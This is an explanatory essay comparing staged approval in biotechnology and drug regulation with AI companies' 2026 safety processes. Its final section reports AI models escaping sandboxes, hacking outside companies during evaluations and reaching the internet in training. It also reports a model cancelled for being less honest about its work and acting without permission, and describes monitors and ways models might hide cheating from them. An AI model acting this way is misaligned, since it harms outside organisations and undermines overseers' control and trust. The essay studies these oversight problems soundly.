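The most important of these precautions was to put the foreign DNA into weakened hosts, bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory. A spill should then do little harm even if somebody forgets the rules. The participants thought such strains could make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". But many of the strains were still being developed, and the statement told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them.

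These rules brought back a form of staged approval, in which precautions would be strictest at the start and scientists could relax them as they learned more. For instance, a random piece of mammal DNA might contain a hidden virus, so researchers had to keep it in the weakest available host, in a moderate-risk laboratory, until they had fully characterized it. They could then work with it under less strict precautions.

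Participants at the Asilomar Conference deferred a few experiments because they did not trust the containment then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of organisms that could make harmful products. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the meeting's guidelines became the model for those of the US National Institutes of Health.

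Containment requires a tested barrier, and a leak must be very unlikely or survivable. Containment also helps only while the product stays indoors. Berg and colleagues admitted that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria fared outside the laboratory, and wanted this studied before industry used the method on a large scale.

### Redesigning the product: gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that copies itself, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either by reducing the number of mosquitoes or by making them unable to carry the parasite. The drive is useful because it spreads through the wild population.

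Suppose that 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a large mosquito population carry a perfect drive that does not harm the mosquitoes, and that they mate at random. An ordinary gene would stay at about 1 percent. But a mosquito escapes the drive only if it inherits a drive-free copy from both parents, so the drive-free share is squared in each generation. After n generations it is:

(0.99)^(2ⁿ)

The drive reaches about 47 percent after six generations and 92 percent after eight. Releasing a hundredth as many mosquitoes would delay this by only about seven generations. Real drives are less efficient, and after a very small release the drive might die out by chance. Still, a smaller release would mostly delay the drive's spread rather than limit the possible harm the way enrolling fewer patients does in a drug trial.

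The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) nevertheless recommends testing in phases, adapting a scheme from the World Health Organization (WHO). Researchers would plan the work, study the organism in the laboratory, test it in outdoor cages or at isolated sites such as islands, make a series of open releases, and then monitor the effects. They would set conditions in advance for moving from one phase to the next. One hypothetical list requires the drive to enter more than 95 percent of the target species, with less than 1 percent interbreeding with related species over ten generations.

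The National Academies concede that an outdoor trial without physical barriers involves an intentional but limited release, and that the organisms will probably persist. This may be why accounts of the report seem to contradict each other. The National Academies' *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment* (2016) states the conclusion in its title, while Offord's *National Academies Recommend Field Trials for Gene Drives* reports that carefully controlled field trials could go ahead. Both are accurate, but if the drive is effective, a single mosquito carried away by boat could spread it beyond the trial site and turn the trial into a release.

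WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) accepts that separate phases may be impossible after the laboratory stage for gene drives meant to persist and spread widely. Researchers would instead make "a sequence of expanding releases", so most of the safety case must come before the first release. The guidance cites a proposed test for starting field trials, which requires a well-reasoned justification that the mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than unmodified ones, and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control. That standard is close to what one would want met before approving the mosquitoes for general use, and it has to be if nobody can take back the first release.

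Researchers have considered releasing a second gene drive to restore the original gene after the first has changed it. By 2016 they had demonstrated this only in the laboratory. The second drive would leave the gene-editing machinery in the population and could not undo any effects the first had already had on the ecosystem. The National Academies committee advised against relying on it as the only safeguard.

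A better option is to build the limit into the organism. In a self-limiting design, the modification becomes rarer over time unless people keep releasing more mosquitoes. Healio's *WHO updates guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) reported that the company Oxitec had begun releasing self-limiting males, which carry no gene drive, in the Florida Keys. In the laboratory, researchers can also use a "split drive", whose parts they supply separately so that it should not spread by itself, though the parts have a small chance of recombining into a working drive.

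With a self-limiting design, researchers can respond to a problem by ending the releases and waiting for the modification to fade, so a small trial stays fairly small. But a health service has to keep producing and releasing mosquitoes, perhaps for decades, in places that may struggle to pay for it. A self-limiting trial can also show how modified mosquitoes survive and mate outdoors, but not what a permanent drive will do after a hundred generations. Redesign works if the safer version is still worth using and researchers have tested that the modification fades as intended.

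Whatever the design, the people who live near a release cannot each decide whether to take part. WHO asks for informed consent from people who give blood samples or personal data, and for some form of community agreement from everyone else the trial may affect. Community agreement is reasonable if the mosquitoes stay near the village that gave it, but a village cannot consent for a neighboring country they could spread to. In 2024, an expert group was still developing voluntary international guidance on assessing gene drives, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024).

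### Refusing to go ahead: mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life generally uses only one. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems and many of the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might evade both and spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists, including Adamala, had been working towards creating mirror cells.

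The scientists did not think that containment or redesign would solve the problem. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the safeguard might fail, or somebody might deliberately remove it. The scientists recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

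The exception for new evidence brings back the circular problem, since the most direct evidence would come from the organism that nobody is supposed to make. Researchers can learn something from its parts, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. If the cells failed to respond, that would strengthen the case against mirror bacteria. But even if they responded normally, a whole living organism might still overwhelm them.

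The *Science* article has no legal force. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its recommendations do not bind governments or laboratories either.

Refusal has to be nearly universal, because a single laboratory could cause the whole harm. Refusing is also much easier before anyone has invested heavily. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so, unlike the owners of Fermi 1, no company had a finished product waiting for permission. But chemists have good medical reasons to keep making larger and more complicated mirror molecules. Some of that work would also make a mirror cell easier to build, so somebody will have to decide which steps not to take.

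## How often does staged approval go wrong, and what does it cost?

Staged approval can fail in three ways: a test can injure volunteers, a regulator can approve a harmful product, or a good product can arrive late or never. The best evidence on all three comes from drugs, and it is strongest for injuries to volunteers and weakest for delay, because investigators can count the volunteers who fall ill but can rarely identify the patients who died waiting.

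### Injuries to volunteers

The disasters in London and Rennes were unusual. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania pooled 394 Phase 1 studies of non-cancer drugs, which Pfizer had run on healthy volunteers between 2004 and 2011. Of the 11,028 participants, 34 (0.31 percent) had a serious adverse event, according to Penn Today. Eleven of these events were related to the drug and seven to study procedures. The other 16 had unrelated causes, and four of those were in people taking a placebo. The drugs did not kill or permanently disable anyone. A volunteer's risk of serious harm from the drug was therefore about one in a thousand per study.

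In *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, Barton, Cohen and Bush (2024) found a similar rate at a unit in Leeds, with 15 serious adverse events among 3,194 participants in 65 trials. Two of the three researchers worked for the company that ran the unit. Trials giving a drug to people for the first time had fewer adverse events than the others, possibly because their doses start low.

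These averages are a poor guide to the risk of disasters, which tend to affect a whole trial at once. All six men who received TGN1412 became critically ill. The relevant sample in the Pfizer data is therefore the 394 trials, not the 11,028 participants. By the rule of three, 394 trials without a disaster are still consistent with a rate as high as about one in 130. The true rate is surely much lower, since more than 100,000 healthy people join such studies every year and the disasters in London and Rennes were ten years apart.

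The Pfizer data also count places in studies rather than people, and only 4,620 people filled the 11,028 places. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about the cumulative risk to people who volunteer repeatedly. A study that looks at one trial at a time could easily miss a harm that builds up over several trials or appears years later.

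Cancer patients face much more danger. Treatment killed about 0.7 percent of the nearly 14,000 patients in US government-sponsored Phase 1 trials for solid tumours between 2000 and 2019.

### Harmful drugs that get approved

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. It counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawal from the market for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), and a public safety communication from the FDA. Seventy-one of the drugs (32 percent) had at least one.

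Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The other 120 were warnings, and a drug may still do more good than harm once doctors know who should not take it. The events therefore do not show that the FDA wrongly approved a third of its drugs. Nicholas Downing told Pharmacy Times, in *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, that the number of later findings showed that the FDA took its responsibility for monitoring drugs seriously. But he added that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear, and the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

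Much of this follows from the size and length of the trials. Most trials used for approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A six-month trial cannot reveal a harm that takes a year to develop.

Haste may also contribute. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to fund its reviews, and the agency has agreed to target dates for completing them. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals clustered just before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but Downing and colleagues also found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved close to a deadline.

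Reviewers who were running out of time may have approved drugs that they would otherwise have examined for longer. But difficult applications also take longer to review, so more of them will reach the deadline even if nobody rushes. Downing's data give some support to this second explanation. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. That would be odd if speed itself were the problem, and the most likely reason is that the quick approvals were the easier applications.

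### Good drugs that arrive late or never

In the 1970s, critics of the FDA argued that the 1962 amendments had created a "drug lag". William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States, and those that reached both countries tended to reach Britain first.

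The economist Sam Peltzman counted new drugs instead. American companies introduced about 40 a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier market to predict how many there would have been without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it. He also found little evidence that the drugs the law kept out were worse than the ones it let through, so he thought patients had lost much more than they gained.

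His critics replied that counting new drugs treats a slightly altered antihistamine as equal to a new antibiotic. They also pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and argued that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, the amendments explain a large part of it, but not all.

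Approving a drug earlier does not always help patients. Wardell argued that the heart drug practolol, which doctors could prescribe in Britain but not in the United States, might save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker largely withdrew it in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type did save many lives after heart attacks, so Wardell had a point about the delay, though practolol was an unfortunate example.

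The comparison with Britain cannot show the overall harms and benefits of drug approval, because Britain had its own safety reviews from 1964. No country with modern medicine has gone without some system of drug review, so researchers can only compare stricter systems with looser ones. The United States before 1938 is a poor comparison because its drug companies had far fewer powerful drugs to sell. Researchers also cannot count the drugs that companies never developed because the trials would have cost too much, or the dangerous ones they dropped because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

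An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 7.9 percent of the drug programmes that entered Phase 1 eventually won approval, after an average of 10.5 years. About 52 percent passed Phase 1. Of the programmes that reached each later stage, 29 percent passed Phase 2, 58 percent passed Phase 3, and 91 percent won FDA approval. Estimates of the cost per approved drug, including spending on failures, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. The higher estimate relies on confidential company data that outsiders cannot check.

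The regulator is responsible for only part of this. A sensible company would run many of these trials anyway, and most drugs fail Phase 2 because they do not work well enough. The review itself took a median of 311 days for the drugs in Downing's study, according to Fricker, which is less than a tenth of the 10.5 years. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that the main cost of approval regimes in general is the experiments a regulator requires before it decides. Hiring more reviewers would therefore save much less time than finding out which trials are unnecessary.

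### How long should testing continue?

A regulator with some evidence about a drug can approve it or wait for more. Waiting makes sense as long as the harm that more evidence is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit patients lose in the meantime. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

Suppose a new heart drug will save 100 lives a year if it has no hidden defect. The regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has one. If it does, each extra year of trials has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. If the regulator approves a defective drug, it will kill 300 people before anyone notices and stops its use.

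Another year of trials would lead to 0.9 × 100 = 90 deaths on average, because the drug is probably fine and patients would have to wait for it. It would prevent only 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15. The regulator should approve the drug now, despite a one in ten chance that it is dangerous.

Suppose the defect causes a cancer that takes years to appear. By the time anyone notices, so many people have taken the drug that 3,000 of them will die. Another year of trials saves 150 lives on average and still loses 90, so it is worth running. If that year reveals nothing, the chance of a defect falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. A second year would save about 79 lives and lose about 95, so the regulator should stop testing and approve the drug.

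In general, if p is the chance of a defect, d the chance that another year reveals it, H the total deaths from approving a defective drug and B the lives a good drug saves each year, testing should continue while:

p × d × H > (1 − p) × B

| Deaths if the regulator approves a defective drug | Why the number is this size | Years of clean trials needed before approval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | The harm appears quickly and stops when patients stop taking the drug | 0 |
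| 3,000 | The harm appears years after patients take the drug | 1 |
| 30,000 | The harm continues after the regulator withdraws the drug | 5 |

Irreversible harm justifies a longer but limited wait. Each year of trials that finds no problem roughly halves the chance that the drug has a defect, so a harm ten times larger justifies only three or four more years of trials. Deaths from delay are also irreversible, but they stop when the regulator approves the drug, whereas withdrawing a drug may not stop the harm it has started.

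The answer depends heavily on d. In trials without pregnant women, d was zero for thalidomide's harm to fetuses, so longer trials would not have helped. When d is close to zero, the regulator needs a different test. The model also assumes that the trial itself is safe, which is not true of something like a gene drive that could spread from the test site.

Regulators have reasons to wait longer than the formula recommends. People harmed by a bad approval can be identified and can sue, but it is usually hard to tell who would have lived if a good drug had been approved a year sooner. Officials are also not often honored for approving a drug early, while President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the market.

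### A different threshold for each disease

The same reasoning applies to the statistical standard for showing that a drug works. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what threshold would do patients the least total harm. A stricter threshold rejects more useless drugs, which expose patients to side effects without any benefit, but it also rejects more drugs that work.

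They used US data on death and disability to measure how bad each disease was. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times looser than the standard. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for a long time, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the standard.

The pattern also holds outside cancer. An earlier version of the work, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best threshold at 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3 percent for diabetes. The best trial size also depends on the disease. It was 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer, because delay harms dying patients more and a wrong decision about a common disease affects more people.

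The general lesson seems right, but the exact numbers depend on the assumptions. In the model, every drug has a 50 percent chance of working before the trial, and useless drugs are equally harmful whatever the disease. In a later version for cancer, raising the assumed chance that a drug is useless from 65 to 80 percent cut the best threshold for brain cancer from 48 to 19 percent.

A loose threshold also makes approval weaker evidence that a drug works. If 35 percent of the drugs tested for pancreatic cancer work, about a third of those approved at a threshold of 27.8 percent would be useless, compared with about one in twenty at the standard threshold. Dying patients might well accept those odds, but they should know about them, and somebody would have to pay for the useless drugs.

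The FDA's usual standard is stricter than a 2.5 percent chance of a useless drug passing by luck. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the agency has traditionally wanted at least two good trials, and a useless drug has only about a one in 1,600 chance of passing two by luck. For a fatal disease with no treatment, accepting one trial instead of two may be a more important concession than loosening the 2.5 percent threshold.

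### What the Covid-19 vaccines saved time on

Pfizer and BioNTech first gave their Covid-19 vaccine candidates to volunteers in Germany on April 23, 2020. They began a trial of about 44,000 people on July 27, applied to the FDA on November 20, and received emergency authorization on December 11. The process took 232 days instead of the usual ten years or so.

The companies saved time mostly by shortening the gaps between stages. A company normally waits for complete results from one phase, decides whether the next is worth funding, raises the money, and builds a factory only when the product looks likely to succeed. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several versions of their vaccine at once and planned the large trial before choosing one. Companies also began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and governments paid for much of this. The FDA reviewed data as they arrived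 and took three weeks to review the final application.

This overlap mainly put money at risk. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021 after disappointing early results, and any work on later stages was wasted. But the companies kept the progression rule, since the large Pfizer trial began only after early volunteers had taken the vaccine without serious problems.

They could not save much of the time needed to gather evidence. Half of the 232 days passed between the start of the large trial and the application. The investigators had to wait for participants to catch Covid-19 in their ordinary lives, and counted 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. The FDA also wanted investigators to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within that time. The trial would have taken longer if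 the disease had been rarer that autumn, however much money governments spent.

Even a trial of that size could not reveal very rare harms. In April 2021, US officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of nearly seven million recipients, developed unusual blood clots. Approving the vaccines quickly made continued safety monitoring important, though it did not cause the clots.

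### When the promised trials do not arrive

The FDA sometimes approves a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The agency introduced this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. A drug for a serious condition can qualify by changing a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out with due diligence.

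Accelerated approval is a form of staged approval in which the general public takes part in one of the stages, and it often works. The FDA gave accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. By the time of the study, 33 had received ordinary approval, 11 had left the market and eight were still pending. Only two of the withdrawals were for safety reasons.

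The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs, or 69 percent. That figure includes ordinary additions to the label, so it is not comparable with Downing's 32 percent. But Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval as among others. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept that risk, but it is harder to justify when a drug stays on sale for years without proof that it works.

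Pregnant women took Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, for 12 years before it left the market. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 because it seemed to reduce births before 37 weeks. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women did not come out until 2019, and they showed no benefit. The FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

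Approval changes the company's incentives. Before approval, each month of delay in a trial costs the company sales. Afterwards, it is already selling the drug, and a failed trial would end those sales. The trial also becomes harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have little reason to accept a 50 percent chance of a placebo.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs. But a drug still stays approved unless the FDA acts to remove it. Conditional marketing authorisation, the European Union's version, lasts one year at a time, and the company has to apply to renew it.

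## What checks does an AI model pass before it is trained, tested and used?

An AI company mostly decides for itself when to start training a model, when its staff may use it and when customers may. A drug company, by contrast, cannot begin testing on people until the FDA has had a chance to object. Until recently, most AI companies' safety policies concentrated on the decision to release a model to customers, which makes sense only if the model can do little harm before then.

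### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed this in January 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepted that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, because they mainly endanger their users. But it argued that a powerful model could harm the public while still inside the company. A thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, or an employee could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue a goal nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, possibly even during training.

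The risk of theft makes training harder to reverse than release. A company can take a model off the market or forbid its staff to use it, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities, secure its weights before building a more powerful model, and test it for dangerous abilities before many of their own staff used it.

METR gave no example of a model causing trouble by itself before release. Several followed in 2026.

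OpenAI had built a model to work on a single problem for very long periods, and had given it to staff for limited, monitored use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. In one exercise, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the exercise's rules, which called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do this, it had to get out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off outside networks. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a way out after about an hour.

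OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen it, so nobody could take the result back. Six later record-setting entries cite the post. The result itself was harmless.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole session rather than one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a few of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. This is limited evidence, because there were few replays and the model does not always repeat its mistakes. OpenAI judged the remaining bad behaviour to be minor, so it restored limited access. This is roughly what should happen in an early drug trial, where limited exposure reveals a problem while it is still small.

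OpenAI published that account on July 20. The next day, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. The OpenAI agents responsible broke in during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the protections on the company's public products at the time would probably have prevented the breach. OpenAI's monitoring of research had concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Its models therefore had stronger safeguards when customers used them than during a test of their hacking ability. One reason is that evaluators have to remove some of the safeguards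 that make a model refuse if they want to measure the most it can do.

Other companies had similar accidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. In August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during testing by an outside firm, Irregular, because a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. Google disclosed in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

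These cases are weaker evidence for METR's third danger than they may seem, because a model's job in a hacking test is to attack something, and an attack on the wrong target need not come from a hidden aim. But they show that an ability dangerous enough to restrict after release is also dangerous during the test that measures it. They also show how slowly companies can notice, since Google disclosed the event four months after it happened.

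The clearest case during training came on September 20. A research model that OpenAI was training got limited internet access through a network configuration mistake, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The model used the access to query a public chatbot, so the known harm was slight. But OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening the isolation meant to prevent such access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

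### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's internal rules have changed quickly since July. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy in place since 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this threshold. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The FDA can similarly stop a trial when it "cannot confirm" that the trial avoids unreasonable risk. OpenAI, however, imposed the pause on itself. It told the US government about the delay voluntarily, according to a White House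 official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight.

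This resembles raising the dose in a drug trial, but without a published rule for when to proceed. OpenAI explained the purpose of the smaller runs, but neither this post nor *Path to Astra* gives a result that would have kept the large run on hold. The company restarted the large run on August 28, after its new safety and security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It may well have had an internal standard, but without seeing one, outsiders cannot tell whether the smaller runs could have changed the decision. Whether small runs can predict the behaviour of large ones is a separate question.

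Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

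OpenAI's rule treats uncertainty as a reason to stop, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. In the drug trial at Rennes, staff gave the other volunteers another dose while still unsure what had made the first man ill. The rule's weakness is that it allows thirty minutes for the alert and another thirty for the staff, a total of about as long as the long-running model took to get out of the sandbox.

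Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity being monitored, though this varies widely.

On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face breach, which gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. Passing a test based on a past accident is good evidence that a model will not repeat that accident, but weaker evidence that it will not cause a different one. OpenAI planned to release Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group first, and Fortune (2026) reported that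 the release was already some weeks late.

### A safety case before training continues

California now asks driverless-car companies for a safety case, and OpenAI has begun to ask its own researchers for something similar. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that companies use safety cases when deciding whether to develop a model, as well as whether to deploy it.

Training is difficult to cover in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. A reactor should still be much the same a month after its safety case is written, whereas training is meant to change the model, so the argument has to cover whatever the model might become before the next review.

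OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, eight days after a model in training reached the internet. The paper said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model more complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

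*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the documentation's three technical parts. They cover how the training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the sandbox contains the model, and how quickly monitors would notice a problem.

Researchers look for training exercises that a model can pass by cheating, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. They also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it while still cheating, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of warning.

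For containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. This is a sensible test because the checkpoints are similar to the model the sandbox has to contain. The test is also risky, and the guidelines call for a safety analysis first. Researchers should keep records of what the agents did that nobody can alter afterwards.

The rules about people are the most unusual part of the guidelines. After the training team makes its case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds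 a new flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing every run that depends on that case.

The written dissent resembles the second team that Ord and colleagues wanted for collider experiments. The vetoes should help too. If each of three leaders had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judged independently, there would be about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one of them would stop the run. But they read the same document, work for the same company and know what a delay would cost it, so they are likely to miss some of the same things.

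The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced model. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, because the three leaders are at about the same level of management. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempt to escape as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is a warning before anything has broken, like the first signs of flutter in a test flight.

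OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to pretraining or to the model's use by staff or customers.

### Three stages and a cancelled release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it. The model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

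OpenAI's safeguards change as a model moves from training to internal use. During training, when nobody can yet rely on the model to behave well, the company depends mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees are using a model, it may have access to the internet and to the company's chat, code and internal systems, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. If staff decide to stop a research model's output, they can use a central control that does so within 35 seconds of the order, IT之家 reports.

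This has most of the parts of staged approval. The sandbox is an exposure limit, and the reviews are a progression rule, though OpenAI has not published what result would make a model fail a review. It also makes the final decision itself. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

These internal checks can stop a release. In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released that month. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new version was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission. A good result for one model therefore does not guarantee a good result for the next in the series.

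Cancelling the release was easier than refusing to license a finished reactor. OpenAI lost the product, but it hoped to train later models from the same base, so it kept much of what it had paid for. A regulator of AI might therefore feel less of the pressure that Justice Douglas described in the Fermi 1 case. But the cancelled model still exists, so it could still be stolen or misused internally.

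In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with the independent assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Reassuring answers to all four questions would support a safety case much better than OpenAI's assurances alone.

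Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. The assessors can publish findings that embarrass OpenAI, but the agreements as described do not let them veto a training run.

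### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Most of the checks so far apply to a model that already exists, but Anthropic has delayed a model before training it. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had, and wanted time to improve both, including the security of the model's weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

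This timing fits METR's argument about theft, since a company has to secure the weights before there are any to steal. Delaying pretraining does not necessarily stop other work, because Anthropic can continue reinforcement learning on the models it already has.

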